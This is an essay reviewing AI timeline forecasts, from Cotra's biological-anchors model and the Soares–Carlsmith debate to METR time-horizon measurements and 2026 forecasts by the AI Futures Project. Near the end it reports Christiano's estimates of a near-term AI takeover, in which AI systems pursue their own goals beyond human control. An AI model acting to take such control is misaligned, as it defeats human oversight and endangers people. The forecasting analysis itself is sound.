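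Erdil concluded that AI would at first need at least as much running compute as the people it replaced. At the end of 2024, all Nvidia data-center chips combined performed about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, equal to only four million human brains by Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power. Erdil calculated that in 20 years, spending $10 trillion a year on computing could provide ten times as much computation as all human brains. He didn't expect software improvements alone to let AI replace people much sooner, since AI researchers also need data and computing power for experiments. He gave about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for several months within the next decade without a large increase in computing power.

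Erdil was answering people who expected full automation within a few years. His estimate of twenty years from 2025 gives a date of 2045, seven years before Cotra's original median, although he was forecasting something that may be harder to achieve than what she required. His estimate therefore does not support the claim that her 2020 forecast was too early.

A shortage of compute for running models would also be less of a problem if training took as much compute as Cotra expected. In the medium-horizon example, the chips that complete a three-month training run in 2044 could run about 500 million copies of the model. The shortage would be more serious if Soares is right that training takes much less. Chips that complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in three months could run only about 130,000 models at the speed of a human brain, so transformative AI might be delayed by a lack of chips even after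 somebody had trained a capable enough model. But if running a model also takes only 10¹³ FLOP per subjective second, the same chips could run 13 million copies.

According to Astral Codex Ten, most dates under discussion by February 2026 ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Later dates came mainly from people who, like Lin, expected current methods to fail.

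## Soares's other evidence, and forecasting from what AI can do

Soares had no compute model of his own. Besides objecting to Cotra's, he gave five reasons for thinking AGI would probably arrive by 2070, all concerning what AI could already do and how fast it had improved. In 2021, forecasters judged such evidence mostly by impression. They have since learned to measure some of it, mainly by the length of the tasks AI can complete. By November 2026, the best models could complete software tasks that take a person about a week, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027.

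### The distance covered since 1970

Soares thought AI had plausibly come further since 1970 than it still had to go. At the same average pace, it would cover the rest in less than another 50 years, and the pace had recently increased.

In his replies in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith found this intuitively appealing but very uncertain. He thought AI could turn out to be like brain emulation, which means simulating a whole brain on a computer. Neuroscience had made impressive progress for more than 50 years, but he thought researchers might have done less than half the work that emulation requires, because the brain is so complicated and much of the work is slow data-gathering.

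He also referred Soares to Cotra's warning about the limits of "subjective impressiveness extrapolation", judging how impressive AI systems seem and projecting that impression forward. Impressiveness has no unit of measurement, so two people can watch the same progress from chess programs to GPT-3 and disagree about whether it covers most of the distance to AGI or a tenth of it.

### The barriers that fell

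Soares recalled that in about 2006, people said AGI was far off because computers couldn't recognize ordinary images, play Go or StarCraft, write simple programs, or solve Winograd schemas, sentences where it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. By 2021, AI could do nearly all of this. Around 2014, Soares noticed that people at conferences had stopped boldly naming things AI couldn't do and now avoided saying what would still be impossible in a few years. They could still name really good programming and theorem proving, but he thought AI that could do those would be "a hair's breadth away from full AGI already".

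Carlsmith pointed out that researchers have an incentive to devise new concrete tests as AI passes the old ones. Carlsmith also noted that AI couldn't do a huge amount of ordinary human work. To dismiss this, Soares would have to expect AI to take over most mental work almost all at once, and Carlsmith asked why he would expect that. In Cotra's model, by contrast, AI masters short tasks well before long ones.

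Soares's remark about programming and theorem proving is now partly testable. The models of 2026 write software and solve difficult mathematical problems, but none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. These abilities arrived before the general competence that Soares expected to come with them, though AGI may still follow soon.

### How the world looks before an invention

Anecdotes about the Wright brothers and about Enrico Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor, gave Soares the impression that when a technology is close, the world looks much as it did in 2021. He admitted that it might look the same when the technology is a little way off. When a technology is very far off, though, experts can point to specific technical hurdles, and he thought AI had passed that stage a few years earlier.

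Carlsmith doubted that people understood AI well enough to recognize the hurdles. Engineers know enough about very fast interstellar spacecraft to say what fuel and materials they would need, but AI researchers were still "groping around". Once someone proposes a specific route to AGI, such as scaling up neural networks, people can identify possible hurdles, including compute, data and training environments. Cotra tried to measure the compute hurdle in her forecast.

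When Carlsmith asked which hurdles AI had cleared, Soares agreed that he meant things like image recognition and Go, and more generally what a human brain does easily in half a second. A commenter found this ambiguous because in half a second a brain both performs a task and learns something that will help with other tasks. The commenter thought machine learning had made more convincing progress on performing tasks than on this kind of learning.

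Soares concluded that he was in the "penultimate epistemic state", the last one before knowing of a project on the brink of AGI. He knew of no such project, but he wouldn't have been very shocked to hear of one in two, ten or twenty years. Carlsmith asked whether Soares would once have said that image recognition and Go had to come before AGI and, if so, how he could distinguish them from the many things AI still couldn't do. Soares conceded that he had exaggerated slightly, since he would expect to see some kinds of theorem proving just before AGI. But he thought that early AI's inability to pick out shapes and edges in a picture had been much stronger evidence that AGI was far off than anything AI still couldn't do in 2021. Carlsmith wouldn't have been very shocked by AGI within five years either, though two seemed a stretch to him.

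This state of mind is consistent with a wide range of dates. Suppose nothing else has to happen first, so that AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year until it does. Soares's 85% by 2070 then works out to 3.8% a year, or 7% within two years, 32% within ten and 54% within twenty. Carlsmith's 65% works out to 2.1% a year, or 4% within two years and 19% within ten. So two people whose probabilities for 2070 differ by 20 percentage points may differ by only a few points over the next two years.

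### Correcting for repeated surprise

Soares had also tried to adjust his expectations until AI progress was faster than he expected about as often as it was slower. He ended up expecting a lot of progress. Carlsmith was broadly sympathetic to this.

The adjustment is sound in principle, because someone whose errors all point the same way should correct for them. It is hard to apply without written forecasts, since people remember some surprises better than others. It also doesn't show how far AI still has to go. Soares summed up his attitude to timelines as "wanna bet?" Carlsmith was open to a bet but preferred to work out his own view first.

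### Why the two arguments are hard to compare

Rohin Shah remarked that Soares's argument is hard to turn into specific disagreements with Carlsmith, and the same is true of Soares and Cotra. Someone who disputes her forecast can change the price of computation or the weight on an anchor and see how the forecast date changes. Soares's five reasons are reasons to distrust a late date whichever input produced it, and none of them corresponds to an input in her model.

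Soares also accused Carlsmith of what he called the multi-stage fallacy: splitting an event into many steps, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying. If every step gets 50%, six steps give a 1.6% chance and three give 12.5%, whatever the event is. Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe lies between these figures, and Soares suspected that the method had produced it. As with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast, the risk is setting the later probabilities too low, and Soares thought they should be close to 100%. When he tested himself, he got 77% for catastrophe with three steps but 69% with six, and he took the difference as a sign that he hadn't fully corrected for the problem either.

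Carlsmith answered that some events do require several things to happen. AI has to arrive, making it safe has to be difficult, and people have to fail to do it. He thought reasonable people could be unsure about each of these separately. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

This criticism doesn't apply to Cotra's model, which adds up the probabilities from alternative anchors instead of multiplying the probabilities of successive steps.

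The date mattered to Soares because most of the chance he gave humanity of surviving came from the possibility that AGI would take longer than he expected. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is about what happens if somebody builds superhuman AI, not when. They consider the date much harder to predict than the outcome. The opening chapter deals with questions whose answers don't depend on a date. According to *Resources for Chapter 1* in the book's online supplement, it explains what intelligence is and discusses whether machines can become smarter than people and whether intelligence has a practical ceiling.

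### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures what AI can do by the length of the tasks it can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and had AI models attempt the same ones. They estimated how each model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, however quickly the model works. For example, a model that nearly always completes ten-minute tasks, completes half of two-hour tasks, and rarely completes day-long ones has a horizon of two hours.

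GPT-3's horizon was about nine seconds. METR released its latest results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. This is faster than the average pace since GPT-3, because going from nine seconds to 40 hours takes 14 doublings, or one about every five and a half months over the past six years or so.

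The speedup began before 2026. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures, including METR's. The best explanation was a jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speedup.

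Soares's adjustment for surprise is easier to make when forecasts of the time horizon are written down. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this already seemed much too low, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. By November the best horizon was about a work week, or roughly 40 hours, which was near the top of her range. Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but progress was slower than that.

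### How far to trust the trend

The horizons of the newest models are hard to measure because few of the test tasks are long enough. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks estimated to take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, out of 228. Even so, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At the current pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in about four months. The growth rate could still be distorted if METR gave the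 harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are only slightly harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models' time horizons are now well past 30 minutes, so the easy doublings can't explain their recent growth.

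A 50% success rate is too low for many jobs. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of more than ten hours, but an 80% horizon of only about one hour. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR notes that the two horizons have grown at similar rates. It also notes that models do substantially worse when evaluators judge their work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

Most of the tasks have answers that a computer can check, so they also suit reinforcement learning. The November update added work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. AI with a week-long horizon in software therefore can't necessarily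 do a week of other kinds of work. This partly supports Carlsmith's reply to Soares, because AI has mastered short tasks before long ones and some kinds of work before others. But in software, it went from tasks of a few seconds to tasks of a week in only about six years.

### Two kinds of horizon

METR's time horizon, which describes what a finished model can do, is different from Cotra's effective horizon length, which describes how much experience one training example takes. The two are easy to confuse, especially since some writers, including Greenblatt, call METR's measure "horizon length" too.

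A longer effective horizon means that training takes more compute, so transformative AI comes later, whereas a longer time horizon means that AI is already more capable, which is a reason to expect transformative AI sooner. If somebody entered METR's 40-hour time horizon into Cotra's formula as the effective horizon (144,000 seconds), the compute needed to train her brain-sized model would rise from 6.5 × 10³⁰ to about 9 × 10³⁵ FLOP. The forecast would also get later every time a model learned to complete longer tasks.

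The time horizon can still be evidence about the effective horizon. A model may get feedback on every word for most of its training and then complete a task that takes a person a week. If developers can extend that to tasks lasting months without training on a great many of them, Cotra's short-horizon anchor will look much more plausible than her long one. If they need that training, the longer anchors will look better.

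### From task lengths to dates

Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development. One of the milestones the group forecasts is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

To estimate when this milestone will arrive, the forecasters first choose the time horizon an Automated Coder would need. They then use the past trend to estimate how much effective compute it would take to reach that horizon, and forecast when a developer will have that much. The last step is the same as in Cotra's model, but the forecasters base the compute requirement on the tasks AI can do instead of on the brain.

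In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo guessed that an Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of one year, or about 2,000 working hours. Getting there from one hour takes 11 doublings. At his estimate of four months per doubling, a simplified calculation puts the date 44 months after February 2026, in late 2029. His earlier requirement of three years would add only about six months. But Kokotajlo (2026) gave a median of mid-2028, more than a year before the calculated date, because his model doesn't assume a fixed doubling time. His colleague Eli Lifland's median was mid-2030. Three months earlier, their medians had been late 2029 and early 2032.

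By August the group had become less satisfied with this method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about how much the doublings should speed up, which can change the forecast date enormously.

The group therefore added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19 times a programmer's unaided speed. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028. Another method extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates, which the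 AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. But the forecasters chose the inputs themselves and acknowledged that they might have been biased toward their existing views. The figures for programmers' speed also relied partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them.

### The November 2026 forecast

The latest forecast gives much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on November 10 that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Such AI could do any job a person can do remotely, which Cotra thought would be enough to transform the economy.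 The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

The main reason for the change was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the speedup due to AI. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and his colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They tried several ways of turning the new figure and other recent trends into a date:

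| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, using only runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Extending recent gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending how much AI speeds up its staff's work, as employees report it | Mid-2028 |

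The full model gives the earliest date partly because it accounts for AI speeding up AI research. When the forecasters also required the model to match a smaller speedup in May, it gave a later date. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modeling might contain errors.

Much of the evidence behind METR's estimate is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help competitors. METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to interpret what they had seen. The estimate also covers only one company at one time. If the true speedup is close to the low end of METR's range, it is little evidence against the model, and much of the case for making the forecast earlier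 disappears.

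## How the inputs compare with what happened from 2020 to 2026

Cotra forecast that the largest training run in 2025 would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is close to the 5 × 10²⁶ or so that Epoch AI estimates for the largest known run, xAI's Grok 4. Algorithms improved much faster than she expected, and she probably expected spending growth to slow too early. With measured growth rates, models like hers predict transformative AI in about 2030. But nobody has been able to check how much compute transformative AI requires, so better inputs don't settle whether that date is right.

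### The score for each input

In 2025 John Crox published a report card on Davidson's model, the 2023 extension of Cotra's forecast in which AI speeds up AI research. He compared its inputs with Epoch AI's measurements and with companies' plans for the next few years. Alexander, who describes the results on Astral Codex Ten, thinks most of the criticisms also apply to Cotra. Crox found both forecasts fairly close on spending and on the price of computation. Neither accounted for developers running their chips for longer, which increases a training run's compute without requiring more chips. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 1.3-fold a year and Crox put at threefold.

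The table compares Crox's figures with Cotra's own inputs and with the latest numbers from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of statistics updated in November 2026. The latest figure for algorithms is Anson Ho's best guess from February.

| Growth per year | Cotra, 2020 to 2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Crox's comparison | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 4 | 1.4 | Close to the forecasts | 3.5 |
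| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | 1.3 | Close to the forecasts | 1.5 |
| Length of the run | Left out | Left out | Missing from the forecasts | Included in spending |
| Physical compute | 5.3 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.4 | 3.0 | 10 (range 2 to 50) |
| Effective compute | 6 to 7 | 2.3 to 2.6 | 10.7 | 50 |

The latest figures for spending and price multiply to 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in compute that Epoch AI measures directly. A longer run costs more, so the spending figure already accounts for its length. Crox's 3.6 looks slightly low compared with Epoch AI's 90% interval for compute growth, which is four- to sixfold. His use of companies' plans might explain the difference.

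Cotra's forecast of physical compute was accurate partly because she overestimated spending and underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy, and these errors offset each other. At the much lower price of computation she adopted in 2022, Grok 4's training run would have cost well under the $1 billion she had forecast.

Cotra's growth rates after 2025 look much too slow. They imply that physical compute will grow 23-fold by 2030, while fivefold annual growth would multiply it by about 3,000. Epoch AI expects the recent trends to continue until 2030, but they may not last, because the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, its share of new chips doubles every year and is 16 times as large after four years.

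Growth in training compute has also been uneven. GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5 because, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. At fivefold annual growth, a training run about eight times larger than Grok 4's would have been due by November 2026. Developers may have completed one without disclosing it.

### Two uses of the same number

Alexander gives 3.6 both as the measured yearly growth in physical compute and as the growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson expected. The measured figure fits his other numbers, since 3.6 times 3.0 is about 10.7. The expected figure is probably a slip. If algorithmic progress contributes 1.3-fold a year, physical compute would have to grow 2.8-fold a year for effective compute to grow 3.6-fold, but Cotra's rate for physical compute was 5.3 before 2025 and 1.9 afterward. In Davidson's original model,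 physical compute grew about 1.9-fold a year and effective compute about 2.5-fold.

This affects how much of the error comes from algorithms. If the forecast was 2.5-fold and the measured growth 10.7-fold, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 4.3, of which physical compute accounts for a factor of 1.9 and algorithms for 2.3. Algorithms are still the larger error, but physical compute accounts for over 40% of the gap when measured in orders of magnitude. With Epoch AI's newer figure of fivefold growth in physical compute and Crox's threefold algorithmic progress, physical compute would be the larger error.

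### Which correction moves the date most

Cotra's medium-horizon anchor has a median requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which becomes affordable in 2044 with her inputs. The next table shows the effect of changing those inputs from 2025 onward. Every row keeps her spending limit of 1% of US GDP for a single training run.

| Change | Year the run becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| None | 2044 |
| Spending grows 3.5-fold and computation per dollar 1.49-fold a year | 2041 |
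| Algorithms improve threefold a year, up to Cotra's 1,000-fold limit | 2043 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year, with no limit | 2035 |
| Both corrections, with no limit on algorithms | 2033 |
| Both corrections, also counting algorithmic progress since 2020 | 2029 |

Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress barely changes the forecast date. Algorithms reach the 1,000-fold limit in 2031 instead of 2044, and then developers have to wait for bigger budgets and cheaper chips. The date moves by years only if one also removes the limit. Faster growth in spending also changes the date less than one might expect, because spending reaches its own limit in 2029.

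The last row is close to the 2030 date that Crox got by putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Davidson's model uses a different compute requirement and lets AI speed up research.

One 2025 update of Davidson's model, which also gives a date of about 2030, makes its changes one at a time. Using measured growth rates moves full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The other change, cutting the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, moves the date to 2032 on its own, a slightly larger effect. The lower requirement is based on an estimate that the AI of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. It is harder to check than the growth rates because the 2.5% is a rough judgment, with a plausible range of 1% to 10%.

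Ho's best guess, that algorithms improve tenfold a year, would make the forecast too early. If they had improved at that rate since 2020, and effective compute had grown 50-fold a year since 2025, developers could have afforded the medium-horizon run in 2026. But none of the leading models Epoch AI tested in November met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Progress toward a transformative model may be slower than progress on today's tests, as Cotra suspected, or such a model may need more compute than her median estimate. A developer may also be able to afford the medium-horizon run but not have carried it out.

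### Cotra's own revisions

In August 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Cotra published a two-year update that moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She gave it a 15% chance by 2030 (up from 8% in her original model), 35% by 2036 (up from 18%) and 60% by 2050 (up from 46%). One reader of *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) wanted the headline to include the 15% so that nobody would think there was no danger until 2040.

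The most important reason for the change was that Cotra had lowered her threshold for transformative AI. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work in AI research. If AI made that research ten times faster, progress toward an AI scientist that would otherwise take ten years would take one. Automating a single field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them.

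Lowering the bar for transformative AI also made a short horizon more plausible. Cotra had favored longer horizons mainly because she thought a model would need them to learn how to pick up new skills efficiently, and she had since seen little evidence that such training could be done with little compute. But an AI that speeds up AI research might not need that ability, because it could do familiar kinds of programming and get quick feedback. She also gave explicit weight to the possibility that scaling up GPT-style models would be enough on its own.

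Some evidence favored a later date. The newer scaling laws called for more training data, and Cotra was surprised that companies hadn't found more profitable uses for language models. In the discussion below the update, she defended the drop in her new estimates of the chance of transformative AI, from 3.75% per year between 2036 and 2040 to 1% per year in the 2040s. She explained that spending was rising quickly from a low level and couldn't keep doing so for decades, so progress would slow if the boom didn't produce transformative AI.

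One commenter objected that AI research was limited by computation at least as much as by labor, so automating the researchers might not speed it up nearly as much as Cotra thought. Another asked whether she still assumed that algorithms took about two and a half years to double in efficiency, when newer data suggested one year. She had taken ten years off her median, but faster algorithmic progress was not among her main reasons, and she had not corrected her estimate of it, which Alexander later blamed.

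Cotra later gave a milestone well short of transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2028 and a median date of 2031 or 2032. Her 2020 model gave about a 5% chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2028, and about 10% by 2031 or 2032.

In January 2026, Cotra put the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year at 10%. She defined full automation as the point where a leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by no more than 25%. Other forecasters told her 10% seemed a bit high, but in March she wrote that it felt about right again, because she could no longer find a solid trend that ruled out full automation that year. She considered it much more likely within three to five years.

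She also raised her forecast for METR's time horizon at the end of 2026 from 24 hours to more than 100. Part of her reasoning was that most projects that take months consist largely of tasks that take a few weeks, although some work, such as debugging one failing test, is hard to split among several programmers. An AI that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might therefore make steady progress on projects of any size. She doubted this would fully work, because dividing up a project requires understanding the whole. The horizon was about 40 hours in November, so the new forecast looked too high.

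By February 2026, Cotra had become less tentative about the longer run. She told Wiblin in an interview that month that there was a pretty good chance the world of 2050 would be as different from today's as today's is from the world of hunter-gatherers.

### Where Christiano stood in November 2026

Christiano, Cotra's adviser on the 2020 report, expected very powerful AI much sooner than her model had forecast. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano saw a one-in-three chance, on the current path, of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) capable of overthrowing the government within a year.

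A few days earlier he had begun a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people would be unable to stop them. He put the risk for the following year at about 10% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The 10% and the one-in-three chance would be consistent if such a superintelligence had about a 30% chance of taking over.

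A superintelligence of that kind would easily count as transformative, so his one-in-three estimate for a single year is about four times the 8% that Cotra's model gave for the whole period to 2030. But he assumed that nobody slows development down, and he didn't get the estimate from a compute model. It reflects how far an adviser's expectations had moved, but it doesn't independently test Cotra's inputs.

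### Credit for the method

Alexander gives Cotra's method a lot of credit and thinks that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought her forecast very close to the dates people now discuss. In the medium-horizon example, that is true only if the correction removes her limit on algorithmic progress as well as changing the rate. With threefold progress since 2020 and her other inputs unchanged, the training run becomes affordable in 2032 without the limit, but the date stays at 2043 with it.

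He also argues that the choice of anchors hardly mattered because the highest and lowest ones cancel out, so keeping only the medium horizon would barely change the result. The simplified calculation puts that anchor at 2044, eight years before the full model's median, so the other anchors did matter somewhat. At the growth rates measured since the forecast, the same difference in compute would correspond to far fewer years.

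His defense is weaker where he says METR's results rule out the anchor with a horizon of seconds. He reasons that AI can already do tasks that take people seconds and hasn't transformed the world, but this confuses METR's time horizon with Cotra's effective horizon length. If models can complete long tasks after training mostly on short examples, that supports her short-horizon anchor.

### Was the analysis visibly wrong in 2020?

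Yudkowsky took a much harsher view in a later forum discussion. He said Open Philanthropy's analysis had been obviously wrong at the time and his own 2021 critique was clearly correct in retrospect. He blamed the foundation more than Cotra because it had sponsored and promoted her work. He wouldn't have minded if the foundation had labeled the forecast as obviously wrong but perhaps useful to somebody later.

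Cotra's forecast of physical compute counts against this verdict. She expected the cost of the largest run to rise a thousandfold in five years, and got the resulting amount of computation right to within about 25%. That was a bold prediction, but it was based on budgets and chips, not on the brain. Yudkowsky mainly objected to the brain-based compute requirement, which the measured growth rates can't test. Even the arrival of transformative AI in 2030 would be only weak evidence for that requirement, because at 10.7-fold annual growth a tenfold error in it moves the forecast date by about a year. Yudkowsky does seem to have been right that Cotra's dates were too late.

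In 2020, readers could easily have questioned Cotra's low estimate of algorithmic progress, but the evidence then available wouldn't have led them to a forecast of 2030. The medium-horizon date moves only to 2040 if we use the 1.7-fold yearly rate from her main source without her adjustment and remove the limit.

Another participant thought Yudkowsky was being too harsh on the foundation. The report had argued against putting much probability on dates after 2100, though some of its audience considered that reasonable. It had also mentioned that some advisers expected earlier dates. Cotra had moved her own median within two years.

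### How much the free choices mattered

Kokotajlo recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, changing each input to the value he thought was right, and getting a median of about 2030. He regards his later forecasts as building on hers. Yudkowsky, however, argued that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, people may be starting with an intuition and looking for inputs that fit it. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that intuition still played a central role.

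A commenter on Alexander's retrospective suspected that social pressure had influenced Cotra's result, and that if she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she would have adjusted something else to keep the answer sounding reasonable. Alexander replied that she had only one suitable study to work from, and that looking into it had made him less suspicious. The commenter pointed to her 2022 update, which gave an earlier date because of several changes that didn't involve algorithmic progress. Cotra had said that those changes came mostly from further thought and conversation, not events.

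Cotra's inputs offer some evidence for each side. She predicted a $1 billion training run by 2025 at a time when the record was about $1 million, which someone trying to make the forecast sound ordinary would be unlikely to do. But she also lengthened the halving times she found in the data, set low limits on algorithmic progress and assumed spending would grow more slowly after 2025, all of which made the forecast date later. She and Karnofsky may have been right to apply extra caution to such a striking claim, but a wish to sound reasonable could also produce such caution.

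Such choices change the forecast less at measured growth rates. The medians of Cotra's short- and long-horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is 17 years at 2.6-fold annual growth and seven years at 10.7-fold. If we start from Grok 4's 2025 training run and count threefold algorithmic progress since 2020, the short-horizon median becomes affordable in late 2026 and the long-horizon median in 2033. The 2033 date would require growth to continue at the same pace for eight years, but spending would pass Cotra's limit in about four years if it kept rising at its recent rate.
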